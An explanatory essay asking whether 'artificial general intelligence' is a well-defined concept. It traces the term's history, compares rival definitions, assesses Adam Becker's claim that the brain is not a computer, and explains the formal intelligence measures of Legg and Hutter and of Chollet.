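# Is artificial general intelligence a well-defined concept, and does it assume that the brain is a computer?

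## What does AGI mean, and what would make the term well defined?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that can do the wide range of mental tasks people can do. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made it their stated goal, but researchers haven't agreed on a definition or a test for it. Skeptics such as the science writer Adam Becker argue that the concept is ill-defined and that it rests on a false picture of the brain as a computer. These are separate objections, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

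The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Today's leading systems are developed from large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

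### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, was worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that such systems might be modeled on the brain but did not have to be, and that they did not have to be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

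Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that the paper was largely forgotten, and the term was later coined again. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too edgy because he considered narrow AI real AI too, as he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

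The futurist Ray Kurzweil already had a rival label, "strong AI". Goertzel wrote in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that this label had two drawbacks. It implied that existing systems were weak, which did not fit the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" had the attraction of echoing the g factor, the statistical factor that summarizes how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, was never fully happy with it. He wrote that no real system is totally general and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

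For some years only a small group of researchers used the term, and their colleagues regarded them as cranks. Then companies took it up. Legg put the phrase on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015 and defined it in a charter in 2018. By January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it "a very sloppy term", and in April 2026 the company published new principles that gave AGI less prominence, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.

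When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

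### The definitions side by side

They could have named many other definitions. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, collected several in a 2026 essay and called her list very incomplete. The table adds one from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and one from *AGI*, a short guide to the term by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. François Chollet, the machine-learning researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, also appears in the table.

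| Who | AGI is AI that... | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | rivals the brain in complexity and speed, and can replace human intelligence in industry or war | how to measure a brain's complexity; how well the AI must do the work |
| Kahn, quoting Goertzel's book | has a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control, solves varied problems and learns to solve new ones | what degree is reasonable; which problems |
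| OpenAI, 2018 charter | is highly autonomous and outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work" | which humans; whether manual work counts |
| OpenAI, on its website | is "generally smarter than humans" | nearly everything |
| Google DeepMind | is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | which humans; which tasks are cognitive |
| Legg, 2025 | can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do" | which things; typical of whom |
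| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | how to weigh a gap in one ability against a surplus in another |
| Chollet | can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" | how efficiently; which skills |
| METR | automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months | how vast a majority; at what price |

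The threshold can change a lot depending on which people a system is compared with. A system that knows more law than the average adult may still be useless to a law firm, so it could meet Legg's standard while falling far short of METR's. "Most" work is just as ambiguous, since it could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. Roofing and nursing are economically valuable, so it is harder for a system without hands to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter than METR's, which excludes physical work.

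Hardly any of these definitions mention cost. An AI that did an accountant's job for a million dollars a day would satisfy several of them, but it would be too expensive to change accountancy. A well-known survey avoided this problem by asking experts about machines that do every task better and *more cheaply* than human workers. Aguilera Briones (2026) calls such unstated choices hidden parameters in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, and argues that they largely determine whether a system counts as AGI under a given definition.

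The differences between these definitions matter because a system can meet one years before it meets the next. AI has a jagged profile, with very strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people find easy. Toner notes that people could once reasonably expect one system to meet all the definitions at about the same time, because they assumed AI would progress smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human.

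### Four complaints in one word

"Ill-defined" can express at least four different complaints, and the cure for one does nothing for the others.

A word can have a vague boundary. "Tall" is the standard example, since no particular centimeter separates short men from tall ones. People who need a line set one by convention, as a fairground does with a height rule for the roller coaster. "Most" and "reasonable degree" make the boundary of AGI vague in the same way. Stipulating a threshold would remove the vagueness, but often this isn't necessary, because nearly every useful word has borderline cases.

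A word may also have several rival meanings. New York is the biggest city in the United States by population, and Sitka, Alaska, is the biggest by area. Both measures are exact, so further surveying won't settle which city is "really" the biggest. We have to say which measure we mean. Much of the argument over whether AGI has arrived looks like this. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser asked three people in September 2026 whether it had. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google answered that AGI came with the first language models. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so he counts the early LLMs as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow even though it is superhuman. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, denied that today's machines are general, because a truly intelligent system would learn more from far less reading.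 Goertzel had been using Astra and found it fast but without a creative spark. The three disagree a little about what the models can do, but mostly they are applying different standards.

A third possibility is that people understand a concept well enough but have no test for it. "Safe driver" meant something before there were driving tests. The test gave officials an operational definition, which specifies the measurement that decides whether the term applies. But some people pass the test and drive badly, so a term that lacks a test needs both a test and some reason to believe that it tracks what the term means. A test alone is easy to devise. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang about one possible test for AGI, whether an AI could start a company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang said that AGI had been achieved. The criterion is fairly clear, but Kahn reports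 that few AI researchers accept it as a definition of AGI.

The most serious objection is that the term "AGI" is incoherent, like "the town just north of the North Pole", a grammatical phrase that nothing could satisfy. Adding a threshold or a test would not fix such a phrase. AGI may have a similar problem if "general" means "able to solve every problem", and Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is general in that sense. But most of the definitions in the table require only abilities that people already have, which is strong evidence that they are coherent. A critic can still argue that no *machine* could have those abilities, but that is a claim about what is possible, and it presupposes that the term is meaningful.

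The term "AGI" is clearly vague and has competing meanings. Whether it lacks a test depends on the definition, and the objection that it is incoherent fails against any definition that uses human abilities as the standard. The competing meanings are the most serious problem, because two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Will the argument ever end?

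Researchers may not settle on a single meaning for AGI in the way astronomers did for "planet". In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that competent speakers go on disagreeing about some concepts, such as art and democracy, without anyone being confused. He called these "essentially contested concepts". Calling a country a democracy, for example, both describes and praises it. The concept has several parts, which people weigh differently, and new cases keep reopening the question of what counts as a democracy. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against them. Gallie also required that the rival sides all acknowledge a shared exemplar, an original achievement that each claims to be carrying on.

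Aguilera Briones applies this account to AGI and finds that it partly fits. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, what it describes has many parts, and its meaning stays open to revision. People also use it in competing ways and know that others dispute their use. The paper leaves open whether these rival users share an exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, though they differ over which of its features to copy. Based on this partial fit, the paper predicts only that better evidence about what AI can do will not by itself end the dispute.

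The paper considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checks whether it holds under several families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without data on whether AI was replacing labor. The author did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are weak evidence about Astra. The finding that the definitions disagree is more durable.

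Still, the prediction has a limit that Gallie's own examples lack. Everyone would agree that a city with the largest population and the largest area in the country was the biggest. Similarly, an AI that beat every expert at every task, learned each new task faster and cost less would satisfy almost every definition in the table. People could still argue about whether it had a mind, but they would have little reason to argue about whether it was AGI. They disagree most about systems that meet some definitions and fail others.

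### Whom does the vagueness serve?

A vague term can be useful before it has a precise definition. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the term AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The region around San Francisco has no exact edge, but a driver leaving Chicago doesn't need one to know which way to go. Toner makes a similar argument about the past. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and argues that while every existing system was narrow and AGI was still far off, listeners needed nothing more precise.

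Toner argues that AI has now entered the cloud of things "AGI" can mean, so the term is no longer specific enough to be useful, just as "the Bay Area" doesn't help a driver who has reached San Jose and needs a friend's address. Different people now use "AGI" to mean a good chatbot with tools, AI that could run civilization without people, or a replica of the human brain, including consciousness. Toner would prefer that people name the milestone they care about, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that needs no humans to supply its energy and chips. For a general direction she suggests "superintelligence", which she admits is also a cloud, though a more distant one. By her own argument, that term will also stop being useful once AI reaches it.

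The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI is a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly serve the financial interests of those who claim to be building it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. They say the term attracts investment and public money and helps companies fend off regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that a promise with no clear content and no date can hold investors' attention for much longer than ordinary hype because it is almost impossible to check.

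The Astra launch fits this account well, since a company president announced an era, declined to define it and left customers to judge. The account is much less accurate as a history of the term AGI. Gubrud coined the term in a warning about war, and Goertzel's circle adopted it at a time when, he recalls, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was dismissed as "a nutcase". Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That describes how such models learn, but it understates the range of what the systems of 2026 can do. Fried reports that Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game in a demonstration, and helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

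A sharper definition wouldn't remove the commercial interest either. Hanna and Bender themselves observe that the most exact definition available came from a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

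## What exactly is Adam Becker's argument?

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a cosmologist, argues within a few pages of *More Everything Forever* (Basic Books, 2025) that AGI is ill-defined and that the brain may not be a computer. The book is mostly about power. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that tech billionaires have found a philosophy that persuades them their own interests coincide with humanity's. The book also attacks plans for space colonies and digital immortality. It discusses AGI because many of the people who hope for these things expect superintelligent AI to deliver them.

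Becker makes his argument about AGI in "Machines of Loving Grace," the second chapter of his 2025 book, where he argues against Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil forecasts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. By 2045, he says, people will merge with their machines and become a billion times more intelligent, an event he calls the Singularity. The mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which AI that can improve AI leads to rapid, self-reinforcing progress. If people took thirty years to build the first AGI and would need another sixty to build a better one, the first AGI might do that work in a year or even a few days, and its successor would be faster still.

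Becker concludes that Kurzweil's claims "seem excessively confident". To make that case, he doesn't need to show that AGI is impossible.

### The argument in steps

Becker doesn't number his premises, and he takes them in a different order, but they amount to this:

1. Nobody agrees on what intelligence is or how to measure it. So "AGI" has no clear meaning, and neither does the claim that one computer is "twice as intelligent" as another.
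2. Even on a rough definition of AGI, matching the brain may take far more computing power than Kurzweil allows.
3. The brain may not be a computer at all.
4. Human thinking depends on a body and its surroundings as well as on a brain.
5. Exponential trends end, including the trends in computing that Kurzweil relies on.
6. Therefore nobody knows what it would take to build AGI, and confidence that it will arrive soon is unwarranted.

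Becker's doubts about measuring intelligence start with the g factor, whose existence he calls "debatable at best". These doubts weaken the case for an intelligence explosion more than the case for AGI. We need a threshold to say that a machine has reached AGI, and a list of jobs it must be able to do would provide one. But a claim that intelligence is growing exponentially requires a quantity that can double. IQ isn't such a quantity, because IQ tests rank people against one another, and a score of 140 doesn't mean twice as much of anything as a score of 70.

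David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, told Becker that intelligence in any ordinary sense, such as skill at predicting events or playing games, doesn't double when computing power does. Becker also cites researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia, who found in 2022 that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in tasks such as forecasting the weather and playing chess.

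For the premise about computing power, *Machines of Loving Grace* uses a provisional definition of AGI, roughly a machine that can do everything a typical adult can do. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses, the connections between neurons. Becker replies that important work also happens inside neurons, that synapses vary continuously instead of switching on and off, and that chemical messengers and glial cells matter too. He cites a 2008 study, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-wrote, as suggesting that the true figure could be ten million times Kurzweil's upper bound. Kurzweil also hoped to learn from detailed scans how the brain is organized, but Becker reports that noninvasive scans of living brains were hardly sharper in 2024 than in 2000.

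All of this counts against plans to reach AGI by simulating a brain. It counts against other plans only if AGI needs something as powerful as a brain, and Becker leaves that question open.

The claim that the brain isn't a computer is slightly at odds with the claim that it has enormous computing power. The two are consistent if the estimate is of the power a computer would need to simulate a brain. A storm isn't a computer either, but forecasters need a lot of computing power to simulate one. On this reading, Becker's claim that the brain isn't a computer is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's arithmetic and to expect the simulation to be hard. Becker would need a further argument to show that no computer could do what a brain does.

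The premise about bodies means there is more to simulate than a brain. Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, told Becker that you would also have to simulate the body and a world for it to live in. That is clearly relevant to Kurzweil, who wants to upload people and to recreate his dead father. It is less clearly relevant to an AI that only has to do office work. That depends on whether office work requires something like a human body and upbringing, or whether those are just how people happen to acquire the ability.

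Becker's point about exponential trends bears on when AGI might arrive, not on whether it is possible or well defined. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that spread across a pond, and Becker observes that they stop spreading once they have covered it. Kurzweil knows that each technology eventually levels off, but he argues that another has always taken over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that the overall trend continues. Becker replies that nothing guarantees the next replacement will arrive on schedule. This is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates. To conclude that AGI isn't coming soon, Becker also needs the premise that the trend will end before it reaches AGI.

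### Two charges that stand or fall separately

The charge that AGI is vaguely defined doesn't depend on the claim about brains. Even if neuroscientists proved that the brain is a computer in the strictest sense, the phrase "most cognitive tasks" would be no clearer, and there would still be no unit of intelligence.

The claim about brains doesn't show that AGI is vague, either. If neuroscientists proved that the brain doesn't compute, METR's definition would be just as clear, because it concerns which jobs an AI can do and how well. Of the definitions in the earlier table, only Gubrud's mentions the brain, and he allowed for machines that don't work like one.

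Becker accepts a rough definition of AGI for the sake of argument before he turns to the brain. He has to, because "AGI is a long, long way off" only means something if we have some idea of what AGI is. The same tension appears in his interview with Hendrix, where he called AGI and superintelligence "extraordinarily ill-defined" and also denied that AGI would arrive within the four years Sam Altman had forecast.

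Becker probably thinks that the term is vague and has no agreed measure, but that current technology falls well short of anything that would deserve the name. This reading reconciles the two statements, and it makes his complaint weaker than a claim that the concept is incoherent.

If we can't say exactly what we are trying to build, and we don't understand how the brain, our only working example, operates, we have two separate reasons not to be confident about when we will succeed. Someone who rejects one charge still has to answer the other.

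### How firmly does Becker deny that the brain is a computer?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker first suggests that the brain "might not be best thought of as a computer at all". He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is sure that the brain is a machine but not sure that it is a computer, and the zoologist Matthew Cobb, who says that it isn't a computer but is more like one than like a clock. Soon afterwards Becker writes more firmly that brains and computers "just don't operate in the same way at all". But his examples are of modern digital computers, in which a central processor is connected to separate memory. Someone could accept that contrast and still think that the brain computes in some other way.

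He was blunter on stage in Toronto in December 2025, where he said that "the human brain is not a computer", according to MaRS's transcript, *Infinity quest*. He called the comparison only an analogy, the latest in a series that includes telephone networks and hydraulic systems. He gave this as one reason to reject the slogan "scale is all you need", the idea that current AI systems will reach human intelligence if developers make them bigger and give them more data.

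The makers of the OVERSHOOT podcast used a stronger phrase of their own, "false assumption", in their summary of a February 2026 episode with Becker. It combines the claim that the brain isn't a computer, which Becker had already made in Toronto, with the claim that the pursuit of AGI *assumes* that it is. In the book, Becker makes a detailed case for the second claim only against Kurzweil, who proposed to reverse-engineer the brain. In Toronto he came closer to a general version when he linked the idea that the brain is "just like a computer" to the industry's faith in scaling. But a company could believe in scaling simply because bigger models have done better so far, without any view about brains.

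### What he concedes, and where consciousness comes in

Becker's position is more moderate than his tone. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he grants that theoretical arguments suggest that sufficiently powerful computers of the present kind could run an AGI. But he replies that this might be possible in theory and still "prohibitively difficult in practice", especially when nobody has a firm theory of how an AGI would work. He adds that a different kind of computer, or some other machine, might make the research much easier.

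Becker conceded more when he spoke to Riley in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*. He recalled a dinner in Silicon Valley at which people who worked in AI discussed how long it would take to reach AGI, though none of them had a definition of it. He said he hadn't called the quest foolish, because he didn't believe it was. He thinks it is worth finding out what kind of machine, if any, could do everything humans do, and asking what we mean by that. But he rejects the "naive conceptions" of intelligence held by the groups he wrote about.

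In that interview, Becker also added to his doubts about measurement by arguing that a world-class string theorist wouldn't necessarily make a good researcher on aging or AI, even with training. If ability depends that much on the field, then the idea of "a data center full of Einsteins", as he put it, is less useful than it sounds.

When Becker says in the book that AGI is a long way off, he is asking what it would take to achieve "human-level intelligence *and consciousness*", and he counts the lack of a detailed theory of consciousness among the obstacles to building AGI. That standard is much more demanding than most definitions of AGI. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, for example, without having any experiences.

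The pairing makes more sense against Kurzweil than against the AI companies. Someone who hopes to live forever as a computer upload needs the upload to be conscious, because otherwise they wouldn't experience that life. But a firm can use AI to do its accounts even if the AI isn't conscious.

### What he added after the book

In April 2025 Hendrix said that the companies would say AGI had arrived, whatever happened. Becker agreed that they would "definitely" say so, but insisted that it would not have arrived "in a meaningful way". Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Becker was right about what the companies would say, but whether he was right about AGI itself depends on what he meant by "a meaningful way", which he didn't specify.

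Becker also objected to what people expect AGI to achieve, and this objection would hold even if AGI were perfectly well defined and Altman turned out to be right about it. Altman has suggested that a superintelligence could solve climate change. Becker answered that we already have most of the technology we need and that the main obstacle is political, so a superintelligence could solve the problem only by taking over the world.

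When MaRS called him back at the end of 2025 and asked for his scientific reasons, Becker gave several, including that intelligence is "hopelessly ill-defined" and that the history of testing it is bound up with eugenics. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of what people have used the tests for, but a definition with an ugly origin can still be precise.

His other reasons were about learning. GPT-2, an early language model, needed vastly more text than any child hears and still wrote badly, while some children become fluent in two languages within a few years. Becker concluded that AI needs a fundamentally different approach. He doubted that putting a language model in a robot body would be enough, because the system would have to develop through its interactions with the world from the start. He allowed that someone might discover a new approach tomorrow, but said he wouldn't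 bet on it.

The comparison with babies matters a lot if AGI means learning as efficiently as people do, which is close to Chollet's definition. It matters less if AGI means doing people's jobs, since an employer may not care how much text an AI needed in training.

Becker also accused people who fear AI of being vague. In "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", published in The Atlantic in 2025, he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* lists the highlights of his conversation with Becker, a friend, in which they criticized the book. One complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define intelligence and ask readers to trust them instead.

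Religion News Service likened Becker's review to Hanna and Bender's charge that the people who warn most loudly about AI tend to be the ones most interested in building it. But Becker doesn't think Yudkowsky is running a con. He told Riley that Yudkowsky "really believes it".

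## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically?

Researchers have defined intelligence with equations, although Becker calls it "hopelessly ill-defined". The best-known equation comes from Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collects ten definitions of human intelligence, summarizes what they have in common as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expresses each part of that phrase mathematically.

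### Legg and Hutter's equation

An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins them by correctly guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and guess differently. You can describe almost any game, puzzle or job this way.

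The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Σ means that we add up the results for every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter only allow environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Without that rule, they would have had to decide how to weigh earlier rewards against later ones, and the scores would have depended on their decision.

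An environment is computable if a program could generate it, or at least the probabilities of what happens in it. There are infinitely many such environments, so the equation can't give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and point out that IQ tests already depend on it. The "correct" continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

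K(μ) measures an environment's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The same measure applied to strings of digits is low for a trillion zeros, because a short loop can print them, and almost certainly very high for a trillion random digits. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

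The resulting ranking is mostly what you would expect. Deep Blue scores very low because it plays chess well but can do almost nothing else. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. The top score goes to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score. Much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory input, so they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people.

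The equation does not depend on how an agent works internally. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough, and they consider consciousness relevant only if it affects performance. So their definition doesn't assume that the brain is a computer, though it does assume that the agent's environment is computable. They even say that if there were a ceiling on the scores of feasible machines and people scored above it, this would show that the brain isn't just a computer.

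Becker objected that a claim of exponential growth in intelligence needs a quantity that can double. The equation provides one, but it gives little support to Kurzweil's claim because no agent can score more than 1. An agent that scores above one half can therefore never double its score.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

To find K for an environment, you need to know that no shorter program can simulate it. You can't check this by running all the shorter programs, because some never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. So we can approximate K but not compute it. To measure the agent's intelligence exactly, we would also have to test it in infinitely many environments.

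Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test, and they compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so statisticians check for many. If they *defined* randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and we would have to call it random. Legg and Hutter would rather have a clean definition and admit that our tests fall short of it.

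They also outlined a practical test, in which an agent would face a large sample of simulated environments, weighted by a computable substitute for K that accounts for a program's running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward".

### The ranking depends on a programming language

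The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the language you write it in, or, formally, on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call this the reference machine. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. That hardly matters when you are measuring the complexity of one very long string, but here each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

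To see what can go wrong, suppose there are only three environments: a maze, a coin-guessing game and chess. Agent A is good at mazes, and Agent B is good at chess. In the first language, the shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. The second language has a built-in command for chess and an awkward way of describing mazes, so the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits.

| Environment | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
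|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Coin guessing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the first language, A scores (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.6) + (1/8 × 0.1), or about 0.61, and B scores about 0.38. In the second language, A scores about 0.31 and B about 0.56, so B now counts as the more intelligent agent, even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew this could happen, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any version of AIXI there is a reference machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. For the proof, they constructed an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to "hell", where there is never any reward again,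 and every other first move leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. They also proved that an agent that does nothing can come as close as you like to the top score, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Programs that only predict a sequence don't have this problem, because a bad choice of reference machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent also has to act, and if it starts out assuming that some action leads to hell, it may never try that action and so never discover the mistake. One possible fix is to accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that somebody would then have to choose the standard.

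Leike and Hutter designed their reference machines to cause problems, and they call these machines unnatural. Any sensible choice of reference machine would probably rank a competent learner above an agent that does nothing. But nobody has found a principle for deciding which machines are natural. The problem is most serious when two agents have different strengths, as in the toy example, and today's leading AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others.

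### Does a theorem rule out general intelligence?

Some critics argue that the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, makes universal intelligence impossible. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the theorem shows that any two optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Similar results hold for learning.

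To see why, imagine that you have watched the sun rise a thousand times and want to predict whether it will rise tomorrow. Among the logically possible worlds that fit what you have seen, there is one without a sunrise tomorrow for every one with a sunrise. If you count them all equally, predicting darkness is as likely to be right as predicting a sunrise.

The theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, and it means a successful learner must make assumptions that suit the problems it faces. It doesn't prevent one system from being good at law, chemistry and cooking, since the theorem also applies to people, and some people are good at all three.

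The usual reply is that the real world isn't a uniform draw from all possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern to find, while our universe has stable laws. Legg and Hutter say the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but they then need to justify their weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that it makes sense to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but not to rely on Occam's razor to weight those environments.

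In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem. They argue that an AI with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each task shrinks toward zero. This would follow if every task had to be learned separately, but someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for a model's capacity. How much today's models gain or lose from breadth has to be measured by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

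### Chollet's alternative: how fast does it learn?

Chollet thinks AI researchers have been measuring skill when they should have been measuring the ability to acquire it. Developers can "buy" skill at a known task by building in the answers or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. His example from 2019 is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of the system's public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

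So Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with, and what it experiences, into new skills. His full equation takes several pages to set up, but for each task it comes to roughly this:

value of the task × skill reached × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen set of tasks. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information that it takes in during training, so unneeded repetition doesn't count against a fast learner. The difficulty of generalizing is the share of the solution that you can't get from the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples.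 If that program also works in the final test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for the task.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task we value equally for both, and the task's difficulty is 0.5. Each starts with 0.1 of the solution. The first needs 0.4 of experience, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 0.9, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent, a phrase Becker doubts means anything, but only for this task.

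We choose the set of tasks. Chollet says the value of one set over another is "entirely subjective", and he chooses the tasks that people do. He calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for intelligence in an absolute sense. His analogy is physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so we can talk about general fitness, but even the fittest person can't survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

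Chollet's measure is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, since it also requires finding the shortest possible programs, and it too depends on the choice of reference machine. He presents it as a guide for designing tests rather than as the one true definition, and he built the first ARC puzzles for that purpose.

Learning efficiency also may not be what we mean by intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that it is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Legg and Hutter had already asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. People's intuitions differ on this, since the child may learn faster but the adult can do far more.

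### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet that the ability to adapt is what matters, but they object to calling it general. In their view, evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks, and we can't see our own blind spots. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is "actually any good at chess", and argue that he is good only by human standards, because humans are bad at chess compared with computers.

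LeCun's view provoked a public argument in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis called brains "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that people don't have enough of these. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, a real person can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

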